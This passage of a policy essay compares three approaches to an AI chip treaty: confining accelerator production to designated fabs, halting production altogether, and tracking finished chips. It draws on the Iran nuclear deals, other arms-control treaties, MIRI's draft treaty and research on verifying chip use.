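Accelerators have since taken a much larger share of leading-edge production. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to use just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These shares include the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers, so accelerators alone need less. Even so, a list of designated fabs drawn up now would have to cover most 3-nanometre capacity or force a cut in production. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI also expects AI to take a growing share of advanced wafers as new accelerators move to 3 nanometres.

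Phone makers are moving to 2 nanometres, which could briefly make the rule easier to apply. Parties that designated the 3-nanometre lines and barred AI chips from the 2-nanometre ones would be following a division the industry was already making. But AMD's MI400 accelerator uses 2-nanometre dies for its main computing work, and Chiam and colleagues expect other accelerators to follow. Barring AI chips from those lines would force AMD to redesign the MI400 and would hold AI chips a generation back, much as the 2015 deal kept Iran's production at Natanz on its oldest centrifuges. People who want AI to slow down would count that delay as a benefit.

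The list would need more exact wording than the 2015 deal used for Natanz and Fordow. TSMC counts its Arizona operation as one fab, while GeekRadar counts five there, including one where construction began in December 2026. The wording would be harder still for Tainan, where one new 3-nanometre fab should start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another a year later, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). The first is in the same science park as Fab 18, so TSMC could claim that an entry reading only "Fab 18" covered it.

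TSMC could probably cope with sorting its products by site. It manages its six largest fabs through one central system, which it says makes it cheaper to requalify a product, or prove that another line can make it properly. Designated fabs could keep making phone chips, so only accelerators on barred lines would have to move. A bigger difficulty is that customers plan years ahead. AMD intends to make server processors on TSMC's 2-nanometre lines in Arizona, which the rule would allow, and later to make unspecified high-performance products there on a newer process called A14. If those turn out to be accelerators, AMD would need a designation for a line that does not yet exist.

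Samsung is the hardest company to classify. It has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC is also due to make, and has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's data-centre products. Tesla designs its chips largely for cars and robots, but a fast enough car chip could also be useful in a data centre. If the definition of an AI chip covered such chips, Samsung would want a place on the list or compensation for lost business. Intel might object less today, since its most advanced Arizona line makes laptop and server processors, but it is seeking outside customers and would not want to give up the fastest-growing part of the market. Rapidus has no large accelerator business to lose, but a rule that barred it on opening would give investors one less reason to back it.

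China's problem is the quality of its chips as well as the quantity. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, puts SMIC's best stable process one to two generations behind TSMC's. The gap may be larger, because analysts usually class SMIC's process with TSMC's 7-nanometre one, and TSMC has since introduced three newer generations. US export controls also stop TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies. Beijing is unlikely to agree to freeze this gap for 15 years without getting something in return. One possible inducement is Article VI's presumption of approval for AI chip sales between parties, under which China could buy from the designated fabs that its companies cannot use now.

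China would also have to accept that most designated capacity was in Taiwan, which it claims as its territory and which could not easily sign the agreement. The MIRI draft points to a precedent in Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, which allows nuclear inspections even though Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan's fabs might accept inspectors on similar terms. Putting so much production in so few places would also make it easier to disable, which could be good or bad.

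### Treaties that limited both sides

The 2015 deal required only Iran to confine its enrichment, so it is a poor guide to whether great powers would accept such limits themselves. Three other treaties are closer precedents on this point.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows states to make the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, only in small amounts for research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. A state that does so must generally use a "single small-scale facility", which it declares and opens to inspection. No reaction vessel at the facility may hold more than 100 litres, its larger vessels may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not run continuously. The state's total holdings of these agents may not exceed one tonne.

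The convention makes exceptions for small quantities. A state may make up to 10 kilograms a year at one other site for protective purposes, and laboratories may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it. A chip agreement could similarly let universities and start-ups make a few test wafers outside the designated fabs. The convention shows that nearly every country will accept a one-site rule with limits on the machinery. But it is a weaker precedent for chips, because sarin has almost no commercial use and accelerators are among the most profitable products ever sold.

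The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept Grand Forks in North Dakota. Each side could have up to 100 interceptors at its site and could switch once to the other kind of location. Test ranges did not count toward the limit. The 2015 deal similarly let Iran keep a pilot plant for testing centrifuges.

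In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to equal numbers of missile-defence sites and each chose its own locations, which is roughly what Washington and Beijing would have to do with fabs. The limit lasted until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. It was easier to check than a chip rule would be, because satellites can see enormous missile-defence radars but cannot see which masks are inside a fab. The treaty also limited where each side deployed its defences but did not restrict the factories that built them.

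Factories were central to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20. It continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and the first stages of the two missiles looked much alike. Votkinsk closely resembled a chip line barred from making AI chips, because the same workforce made a permitted product similar to the forbidden one. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant, and the Soviet Union had the same right at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, that had once made motors for a banned American missile.

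The inspectors watched the perimeter and the gates for up to 13 years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile and, in some cases, X-ray it. Two hostile governments accepted foreign inspectors living beside working weapons plants, which is more than most chipmakers would have to tolerate. The method would be harder to apply to chips, because a missile stage needs a railway wagon or a large truck, while a standard carrier of 25 finished wafers fits in the back of a car. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the outside of a chip reveals little about what it can do. At a barred line, inspectors would therefore have to go past the gate and examine the masks and wafers.

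## The case for stopping production altogether

If governments closed every leading-edge fab, inspectors would not have to examine masks and wafers inside them. Critics of the 2015 deal made a similar argument about Iran. They wanted no enrichment plants there, so that any enrichment, however slight, would be a violation.

### Zero enrichment and a dismantled Fordow

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, objected to the deal in a speech to the US Congress in March 2015, four months before it was reached. He complained that Iran would not have to demolish a single nuclear facility and would disconnect thousands of centrifuges without destroying them.

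US officials have since argued along the same lines. In June 2026, a senior White House official said Washington did not object to civilian power plants in Iran, only to infrastructure that would let it "jump from civilian power generation to nuclear weapons development", according to *Trump hands Iran a major nuclear concession* (Raasch, 2026). The official's model was the United Arab Emirates, which runs power reactors but has no enrichment plant.

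Iran's stockpile has made this argument stronger than it was in 2015. Before the US strikes of June 2025, Iran held an estimated 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). By the SWU formula, enriching this material from 60 to 90 percent takes only about 62 SWU for one significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb (if the waste is at 20 percent), compared with about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium. An IR-1 centrifuge does a little under one SWU a year. One of the 174-machine cascades that the deal left at Fordow, a small addition to Natanz in 2015, could therefore produce that quantity in about five months, assuming it ran without losses and Iran had adapted its pipework to the richer feed.

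Diluting the stock would remove much of this danger without closing every plant. Producing one significant quantity from reactor-grade uranium takes roughly 1,500 SWU, more than 20 times as much work as producing it from uranium enriched to 60 percent.

Critics also worry that a permitted plant keeps technicians in practice at running cascades and gives Iran a lawful reason to order carbon fibre, vacuum pumps and frequency converters. An exporter can't easily tell an order for Natanz from one for a hidden site. The 2015 deal addressed this by requiring exporters to get approval through a special procurement channel. It did nothing about technicians' skills, but dismantling the plants wouldn't either, because Iran's engineers would still know how to build centrifuges.

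Iran's main reply is that it has a legal right to enrich under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The article doesn't mention enrichment, and US governments have generally denied that it creates a right to enrich. The 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich without settling whether it had that right.

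*The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (Acton, 2026) describes two earlier attempts by Britain, France and Germany to stop Iranian enrichment. In 2003 Iran agreed to suspend all enrichment activities, but it kept making centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, which it said the agreement allowed. The deal collapsed in less than a year. A second suspension agreement in 2004 defined the banned activities in more detail and committed Iran to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean that Iran would give up enrichment permanently. Iran refused, and this deal collapsed the following year.

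Acton concludes that a precise agreement works better than a vague one, even if it permits more than the other side would like. His example is the 159-page 2015 deal, which Iran was still obeying in 2018, according to the US intelligence director. But precise wording alone would probably not have saved the earlier agreements. If the 2004 text had plainly required Iran to abandon enrichment, Iran would not have signed it.

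### The demand in the talks of 2025 and 2026

The United States and Iran began indirect talks in Oman in April 2025. That month President Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested on television that Iran could keep enriching to 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 deal. A day later he said Iran must eliminate its enrichment programme, and in May he told the news site Breitbart it would have to dismantle Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The talks ended on 13 June, when Israel attacked Iran. Talks resumed in February 2026 and ended on the 28th, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran together.

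Negotiators returned to the same questions during the spring ceasefire. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reports that by 10 June the nuclear talks had narrowed to four issues: limits on enrichment, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. A week later, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that settled little of this.

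Iran Watch published the full text as *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). In paragraph 8, Iran reaffirms that it will not acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments agree to deal with the enriched stockpile, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision, but they have still to negotiate the method. They agree only "to discuss the issue" of enrichment itself. The text doesn't mention Natanz, Fordow or dismantling, and it neither bans enrichment nor recognises a right to it. Paragraph 9 freezes the "current status quo" of Iran's nuclear programme until a final deal, which the parties were to reach within 60 days unless they agreed to extend the talks.

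Acton objects that the parties never defined the status quo. Iran might, for example, dig out buried enriched uranium and call it environmental clean-up, which Washington would call a breach. Under the memorandum, talks on a final deal could also begin only after the parties had started to carry out other promises, including the ceasefire, the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz and the end of the US naval blockade. The ceasefire broke down within about two weeks, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Negotiators still met in Doha at the end of June, but the 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal.

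In September Qatar offered a two-page compromise that covered both the blockade and Iran's nuclear programme. Ravid (2026) reported in *U.S.-Iran talks yield little, raising odds of renewed combat* that Iran told mediators it would consider nuclear concessions only after Washington returned to the June memorandum. One of his sources said Washington saw no need to compromise because it thought it was winning.

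Washington's demand has changed. On 6 October Vice President JD Vance asked Iran to do "something meaningful on their enrichment capacity", which Al-Monitor said might mean a retreat from zero enrichment or only a preliminary step. Vance asked why a country that didn't want a bomb would need uranium at 60 percent. His question is a good argument against 60 percent enrichment, but not against the 3.67 percent that the 2015 deal allowed. Iran rejected even a large reduction. A senior Iranian official called recognition of the country's right to enrich a "red line", according to The Yeshiva World's *TEHRAN DRAWS RED LINE*, which relayed a Reuters report.

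By late November Washington again wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the two sides could find a fair formula on enrichment as part of a wider settlement. He was willing to negotiate over the uranium enriched to 60 percent but not to send it abroad. In early December he said "the path of diplomacy is not closed", according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), but the two governments still had no final deal.

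The zero-enrichment demand has therefore not produced an agreement in either year, though two wars and a blockade make it hard to say how it would have fared alone. In *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), the Arms Control Association argues that neither sanctions nor force has made Iran give up what it regards as its NPT rights. Force did halt Iran's enrichment in June 2025, but Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Nobody outside the country can now verify what remains of the 440 kilograms, whereas under the 2015 deal the IAEA knew how much uranium Iran had, even as enrichment continued.

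### Halting accelerator production everywhere

The most direct parallel for chips is the "Chip Production Moratorium" in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper by three MIRI researchers. The moratorium would pause the production of new AI computing hardware worldwide. They think this is feasible because chip plants are few, huge, expensive and fragile. They add that one country might impose the pause alone as a last resort.

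Advocates of a halt mainly argue that it is easy to check. An agreement that permits some AI work requires telling allowed training runs from forbidden ones, whereas under a moratorium rivals would only have to confirm that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips. Satellite images and electricity use could show whether a fab was shut. The paper rates the technology for verifying shutdowns and for spotting new fabs under construction as highly ready, and sees no technical obstacles to verifying shutdowns. It rates the readiness of inspections inside working fabs as only medium, because they would still take significant effort to implement.

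But those ratings favour a halt only if it closes the whole fab. A leading-edge line that switched from accelerators to phone processors would look much the same from space and draw similar power, and it would need the same inspections as a barred line. So governments would have to choose between a halt that is easy to verify but also stops production of new phone and computer processors, and one that allows them but needs inspectors at every leading-edge line.

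Even an accelerator-only halt would have some advantages over a list of designated fabs. Any accelerator made after the starting date would be illegal, so inspectors who found one would not need to check its records. Smugglers could not divert chips from lawful production. Iran's critics also worry that lawful enrichment provides cover for illicit purchases. A halt would remove the similar cover that lawful accelerator production provides, because a company ordering large amounts of HBM would have few innocent explanations apart from making networking chips.

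The wording would have to avoid the mistake of the 2003 suspension, which left in dispute whether Iran could keep making centrifuge parts and feedstock. A chip agreement that banned only "accelerator production" would leave the same gap. SK Hynix might keep stacking HBM, and a mask maker might produce and store a complete set of accelerator masks. Either would shorten the time needed to restart production.

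### How a halt would lengthen breakout time

In the notes to their draft treaty, MIRI's researchers considered ending new chip production, destroying existing chips, or both. They define breakout time as the time from when a group starts trying to build superintelligence to when it succeeds. A group with no chips would first have to make some, and if it had no fab either, it would have to build one. That would take a long time and be hard to hide.

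The gain from stopping production depends on what an agreement removes. The table gives rough estimates of how long a violator would take to get enough chips to start training, based on Epoch AI's figure of 16 weeks from processor die to shipped accelerator.

| What the agreement removes | What a violator must do first | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| New production only | Take existing chips out of monitoring | Days or weeks |
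| Existing chips, with fabs still making other products | Obtain masks, make dies and package them with HBM | At least 16 weeks |
| Existing chips, with fabs closed but intact | Rehire staff and restart the machines, then make chips | Well over 16 weeks |
| Existing chips and the fabs themselves | Build and equip a fab, then make chips | Several years |

A halt to production would do little to lengthen breakout time at first, because the world already has some 20 million frontier AI chips. It would help more as those chips failed. Destroying existing chips would help immediately, but their owners would lose hardware they had already paid for.

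Better algorithms could cancel out the benefit of stopping production, and MIRI's researchers say the gain in breakout time assumes algorithms do not advance. Suppose no new chips were made and, each year, a fifth of the remaining chips failed while better algorithms halved the computing needed to train a given model. The world's chips could then do 1.6 times as much useful training after one year and about 2.6 times as much after two. A moratorium would have to last a long time and probably restrict research as well.

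*Technical Requirements* is more optimistic. It calls limits on existing chips and on algorithmic research helpful, but says they may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. It also says the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon governments adopt it. In 2025, the paper cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If growth has kept to that pace, the stock of computing power is already about five times as large as it was then, and a halt now would leave far more hardware in place.

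### Keeping AI services while chips wear out

MIRI's researchers decided against a full halt in their draft treaty, which lets monitored plants replace ageing chips. They thought inspectors could track chips and verify how people used them, so a longer breakout time was not clearly worth shutting off all AI chips. Aaron Scher co-wrote both this draft and the paper that proposed the moratorium, so he also supports a treaty that allows production.

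Part of the reason is that the draft encourages countries to join by letting those that accept monitoring keep running AI services such as chatbots. A full halt would offer the United States and China little besides safety from each other's AI projects, and both would have to shut down one of their most valuable industries. Iran defends enrichment as a treaty right. No treaty gives countries a right to make accelerators, so neither government could raise the same objection, but both could refuse to sign.

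The case for a halt would be stronger if monitoring stopped working. MIRI's researchers warn that monitoring will become harder as AI improves and might become impossible. They think inspectors can more easily check whether a new model is being trained than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they found it somewhat reassuring that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have since become far more capable, which weakens that reassurance.

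However, a halt would slowly reduce the AI services that people already use. If a tenth of the world's chips failed each year, half would be gone in under seven years, and hospitals and companies would compete for the rest. Those who proposed the moratorium accept that restrictions would slow some benefits of technology, but believe many advantages of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) would remain. But narrow AI also needs working chips, and more efficient software could make up for the losses only for a while.

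Iran would not run short of reactor fuel under zero enrichment, because it could buy fuel abroad, as it already does from Russia for its power plant at Bushehr. But if every country stopped making AI accelerators, there would be no supplier of new ones to replace those already in use.

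## The case for tracking chips and leaving fabs unrestricted

A third group would let chipmakers produce accelerators anywhere and would control the finished chips. Their model is ordinary nuclear safeguards, which apply far more widely than the special rules for Natanz and Fordow. Most members of the NPT accept IAEA inspections under a standard agreement that doesn't limit how many enrichment plants they build or where. Japan and Brazil both run enrichment plants on these terms, and must declare each plant and account for the uranium in it. When Iran revealed Fordow in 2009, the IAEA complained under this agreement that Iran should have declared the plant earlier, but building it inside a mountain near Qom broke none of the agreement's rules.

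### Accounting for uranium

Material accountancy works like stocktaking in a shop. A plant's operator records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves a defined area, and periodically measures what is there. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the main document, a Physical Inventory Listing, which itemises the material by type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA compares it with the operator's records and with its own inspections. Any gap between the records and the stock is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

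MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 10 tonnes of uranium, receives 50 and ships 48. It should have 12 tonnes left. If the operator finds only 11.99, 10 kilograms are missing. The gap doesn't prove theft, because instruments are imprecise and some uranium sticks to the pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether it is too big for these causes to explain.

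Chips should be easier to account for than uranium in one way, since they can be counted one by one and each can have a unique identifier. But accelerators pass through distributors and resellers to buyers all over the world, while uranium mostly stays in a few licensed plants.

### Following a chip from the fab to its work

Tracking begins with an identifier for each chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) suggests using a secret cryptographic key built into the chip, which Nvidia's H100 already has. An inspector can send the chip a message that only the holder of that key can answer correctly. It is unclear how well such keys would resist a government that owned the chip and wanted to copy them. Inspectors who visited in person could use a much cheaper method, which is to stick glitter to the chip and photograph it, because a random pattern of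 glitter is very hard to reproduce.

The fab would enter each good die in a registry, and the packaging plant would link that entry to the finished accelerator. Sellers would then report every change of owner. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a basic registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so every seller would have a reason to check the buyer.

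Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers such as Dell or through distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rules out following the full paper trail of every chip as infeasible. Instead, auditors would pick chips at random and trace each one through contracts, shipping documents and the receiving data centre's records. If a fraction d of all chips has gone missing and auditors trace n of them, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

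1 − (1 − d)^n

If 1 percent of chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But 1 percent of the world's 20 million or so frontier chips is 200,000, enough for a very large data centre. Auditors would have to trace about 6,000 chips to have the same chance of detecting a diversion of 10,000. They would also have to inspect some of the chips in person, because smugglers can forge documents.

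The chips would end up in declared data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would give countries 120 days to submit a register of their large clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction, which would stop owners from reporting chips as scrap and moving them elsewhere.

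Between visits, inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip answers using its key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by copying the key to another device.

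Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to find out:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
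- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Some of these methods work best together. A developer could declare a training run, and inspectors could repeat random segments on computers they trusted and check whether the results matched. Power meters would show whether the chips had done much more work than the developer declared.

Companies and armies would worry about inspectors stealing their models, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The inspected data centre would first send out cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that tie it to specific data without revealing them. The owner could later run the data through agreed tests in the neutral centre, and inspectors would learn only whether the data matched the codes and passed the tests.

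### How feasible the researchers think it is

Much of this goes back to two papers from 2023. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train and that developers keep records explaining them. Governments would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could build up an untracked stock of chips. Harack and colleagues note that the paper's "chip owner directory" is similar to their registry. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker, who later led the 2025 study, argued that preparation could reduce the secrecy problems of AI treaties to the kind that nuclear arms control had managed. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear bases were.

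Baker and colleagues later interviewed 18 experts and outlined a plausible answer to every implementation problem they found. But they expect cheats to be able to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. One expert told them that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of. If the chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors could be added to existing chips, though precise monitoring might need one per chip. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation, but they become less useful as AI takes over the work of the people who might talk.

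Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They conclude that nobody could verify detailed rules for data centres today, but a few years of serious effort could make it possible. They think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. Funding has been small for a project of this size. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work announced in 2025.

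Keeping a registry is much simpler than checking computations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Krawec rates hardware inventories at data centres low because no international body has the power to demand them. Both ratings are plausible, since the list is easy to keep but it is hard to make companies report honestly.

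Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is meant to supply that authority. It would start with identifiers and a registry, then add custody records with random audits, and later require security features in new chips. Finally, members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced AI chips to countries that did not accept safeguards from a new International AI Agency. Belfield models this on the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material only under safeguards. A country could not avoid the pressure for long by stockpiling AI chips, because newer chips soon outperform them.

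Belfield also cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1 percent of all chips made on processes below 7 nanometres, so tracking them would add no paperwork for most of the chip trade. That figure understates their importance to fabs, because their dies are very large and take up a much bigger share of the wafers.

The US Congress is already considering one part of such a system. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect whether smugglers had diverted them, and negotiators may include it in this year's defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite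 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Even if the bill passes, it may not require much. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, Rehman (2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits over location checks. A smuggler who knew when the auditors were coming could move the chips back before each audit.

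Chip smuggling is no longer a minor problem. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2 percent of the world's frontier chips, and it weakens Belfield's September 2024 judgement that diversion was fairly small. It also shows how badly sellers and regulators track chips now, though most of the smuggled chips never had the kind of registry or location check that researchers propose.

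### Why leave the fabs alone

The main argument for tracking is that the danger comes from what people do with chips. An accelerator can train a forbidden model no matter which fab made it. A government could buy every chip from a designated fab, obeying the site rule, and still train that model in secret. Supporters of confinement would therefore need to monitor data centres too, and advocates of tracking can reasonably ask what the list of fabs would add.

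Barring some production lines from making AI accelerators could also waste capacity. Their owners could switch to phone processors only if there were buyers, and phone makers are moving to 2 nanometres. Barring most 3-nanometre lines might therefore leave some very expensive machines idle while hospitals and companies waited for chips. Designating nearly all current producers would avoid most of this waste but restrict very little.

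A fixed list of fabs would also restrict competition. One drawn up today would give most of the accelerator business to TSMC for as long as the agreement lasted. Samsung or Rapidus could build a better fab and still need the consent of governments that wanted to protect their own chipmakers. Under a tracking system, a newcomer would only have to meet the same inspection and record-keeping standards as TSMC. I think this is the strongest objection to a fixed list, because the harm would grow every year.

 

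Older chips are a weakness of tracking. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced more than three-quarters of the world's frontier chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 percent of the total to the buildings that house them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that a cheat could exceed a limit without the regulator noticing by combining registered chips with older unregistered ones. A list of designated fabs would not solve this problem either, since it would affect only new chips.

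### Governments and firms that want no outside limit

Many governments are paying for new fabs at home. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip plants, and China's third national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024. Japan subsidises both Rapidus and TSMC's plants in Kumamoto, and the European Union wants a fifth of world production by 2030. Nobody has formally asked these governments to accept a list of designated fabs, but their spending suggests they would refuse.

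Governments have good reasons to oppose restricting AI chip production to designated fabs. A country with its own fabs is less exposed to an earthquake, a blockade or a rival's export controls. Taxpayers who had helped to build a fab would resent a treaty that stopped it from making the most profitable chips. China might also see the restriction as a permanent version of US export controls.

Chipmakers would object to inspectors as well as site limits. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from companies and their governments if checks on leading-edge production could expose trade secrets. Tracking has the same problem because the records have to start in the fab.

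### Why tracking still bars some production

Supporters of confinement can reply that a registry omits any chip the fab doesn't record. Auditors choose their samples from the registry, so they will never pick one of those chips. At about 60 large dies per wafer, one unreported carrier of 25 wafers would hold 1,500 potential accelerators.

The tracking studies largely accept this. Harack and colleagues suggest following the most advanced lithography machines to find every relevant fab. Baker and colleagues say that chips designed to refuse forbidden work would offer assurance only after someone had found the fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten combine chip tracking with limits on transfers and a halt at any fab that inspectors cannot track, a rule they take from the MIRI draft.

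If SMIC refused to admit inspectors, the other parties could either ignore its chips, which would leave a large gap in the registry, or demand that it stop making accelerators. That demand would make SMIC's lines barred lines. Inspectors would also have to visit Intel's laptop-processor line in Arizona, because an accelerator made there in secret would be missing from the registry too.

Belfield would be even stricter with countries outside the Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement would cover the advanced equipment needed to make AI chips, so a country that stayed out would struggle to build a leading-edge fab for any purpose. A site rule like the one for Fordow would let that country build the fab and make phone processors.

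In practice, both sides would define AI accelerators, put inspectors in the fabs that make them and stop production wherever inspectors could not work. Both would need a registry, because staff at a packaging plant have to know whether a die came from a lawful source. Baker and colleagues mention rules on chip manufacturing as a costly way to gain time if AI advances faster than society can prepare.

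The two sides still disagree about a fab that passes every check. If Rapidus installed the required tracking in Hokkaido, advocates of tracking would let it start making accelerators, while supporters of confinement would make it wait until the parties added it to the list. Rapidus would lose business while it waited, but fewer fabs would have accelerator masks and experience using them. If the agreement collapsed, a tracked fab could keep making accelerators the day its inspectors left, whereas a fab that had been barred from making them would first have to obtain masks and arrange for packaging.

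## Can inspectors tell which chips a fab is making?

Confinement and tracking both require inspectors to be able to spot an accelerator wafer among thousands of lawful ones, which is harder than the job inspectors had at Fordow.

### Why absence was easy to check at Fordow

Uranium hexafluoride arrives at an enrichment plant in heavy steel cylinders. The 2015 deal banned nuclear material at Fordow, so one full cylinder there would have broken the deal, even if Iran had never connected the cylinder to anything.

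Iran could have removed a cylinder of uranium before a visit, but the uranium would have left traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can find single uranium particles on the cloths and measure each one's enrichment. A particle that didn't match the IAEA's baseline of old residue would have been very hard to explain.

The same sampling was less conclusive once Iran was enriching at Fordow again. In early 2023 the IAEA reported particles there enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the process. That explanation would not have helped Iran under the original rule, because any new uranium at the plant was a breach.

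A production line barred from making AI chips would be more like Fordow in 2023. Phone processors and AI accelerators contain the same materials, so swipe samples would be useless on such a line, and inspectors would have to look at the chips' circuit patterns instead.

### Masks and design files

An accelerator mask set is the closest thing to a forbidden input at a line barred from making AI accelerators, because it has no lawful use there. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, each a plate about 15 centimetres square, and fabs track them closely because they are expensive. Inspectors could seal the mask store between visits. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) cite the IAEA's numbered, tamper-evident seals for nuclear material as a precedent for inspecting AI hardware.

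Inspectors can find a mask more easily than they can tell which chip it is for. Someone trying to cheat could label an accelerator mask as part of a phone processor. Mask makers also distort the shapes so that they print correctly, and inspectors can learn little from a single layer about what the finished circuit does.

The design file describes the whole circuit, but few people are allowed to see it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, discusses this problem in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Contracts may forbid a manufacturer to analyse its customer's file, and even with the file it can be hard to judge how powerful the chip will be. If TSMC has trouble judging its own customers' chips, visiting inspectors would probably have more.

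Inspectors at a barred line would only have to decide whether a die was an accelerator, whereas BIS needs exact measures of performance to apply US export controls. Most accelerators have the same block of circuitry repeated many times, with connections for HBM along the edges. Comparing a die's patterns with images of known accelerators should catch a copy of an existing design. It would work less well on a new design disguised as something else, such as a laptop processor with a very large graphics section.

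### Die size and transistor count

Die size is a simpler clue, and an inspector with a ruler could use it to tell the largest accelerators from phone processors on a finished wafer. A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure. The largest accelerator dies fill nearly all of that area, while a phone processor takes up roughly an eighth, so its mask usually carries several copies.

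BIS estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 150 million per square millimetre, a phone processor of 100 square millimetres has about 15 billion transistors, and an accelerator die of 830 square millimetres has about 125 billion.

Some lawful chips are also very large. Apple says its M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors. An inspector who relied on size alone would stop laptop and server processors along with accelerators.

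A cheat could also make an accelerator out of small dies. AMD's MI300X, from 2023, has eight compute dies, each about as big as a phone processor. BIS counts all the transistors in the finished package because it worries that a customer could order a die just below the limit and hire another company to package it into something more powerful. An inspector who saw only the wafer could miss this.

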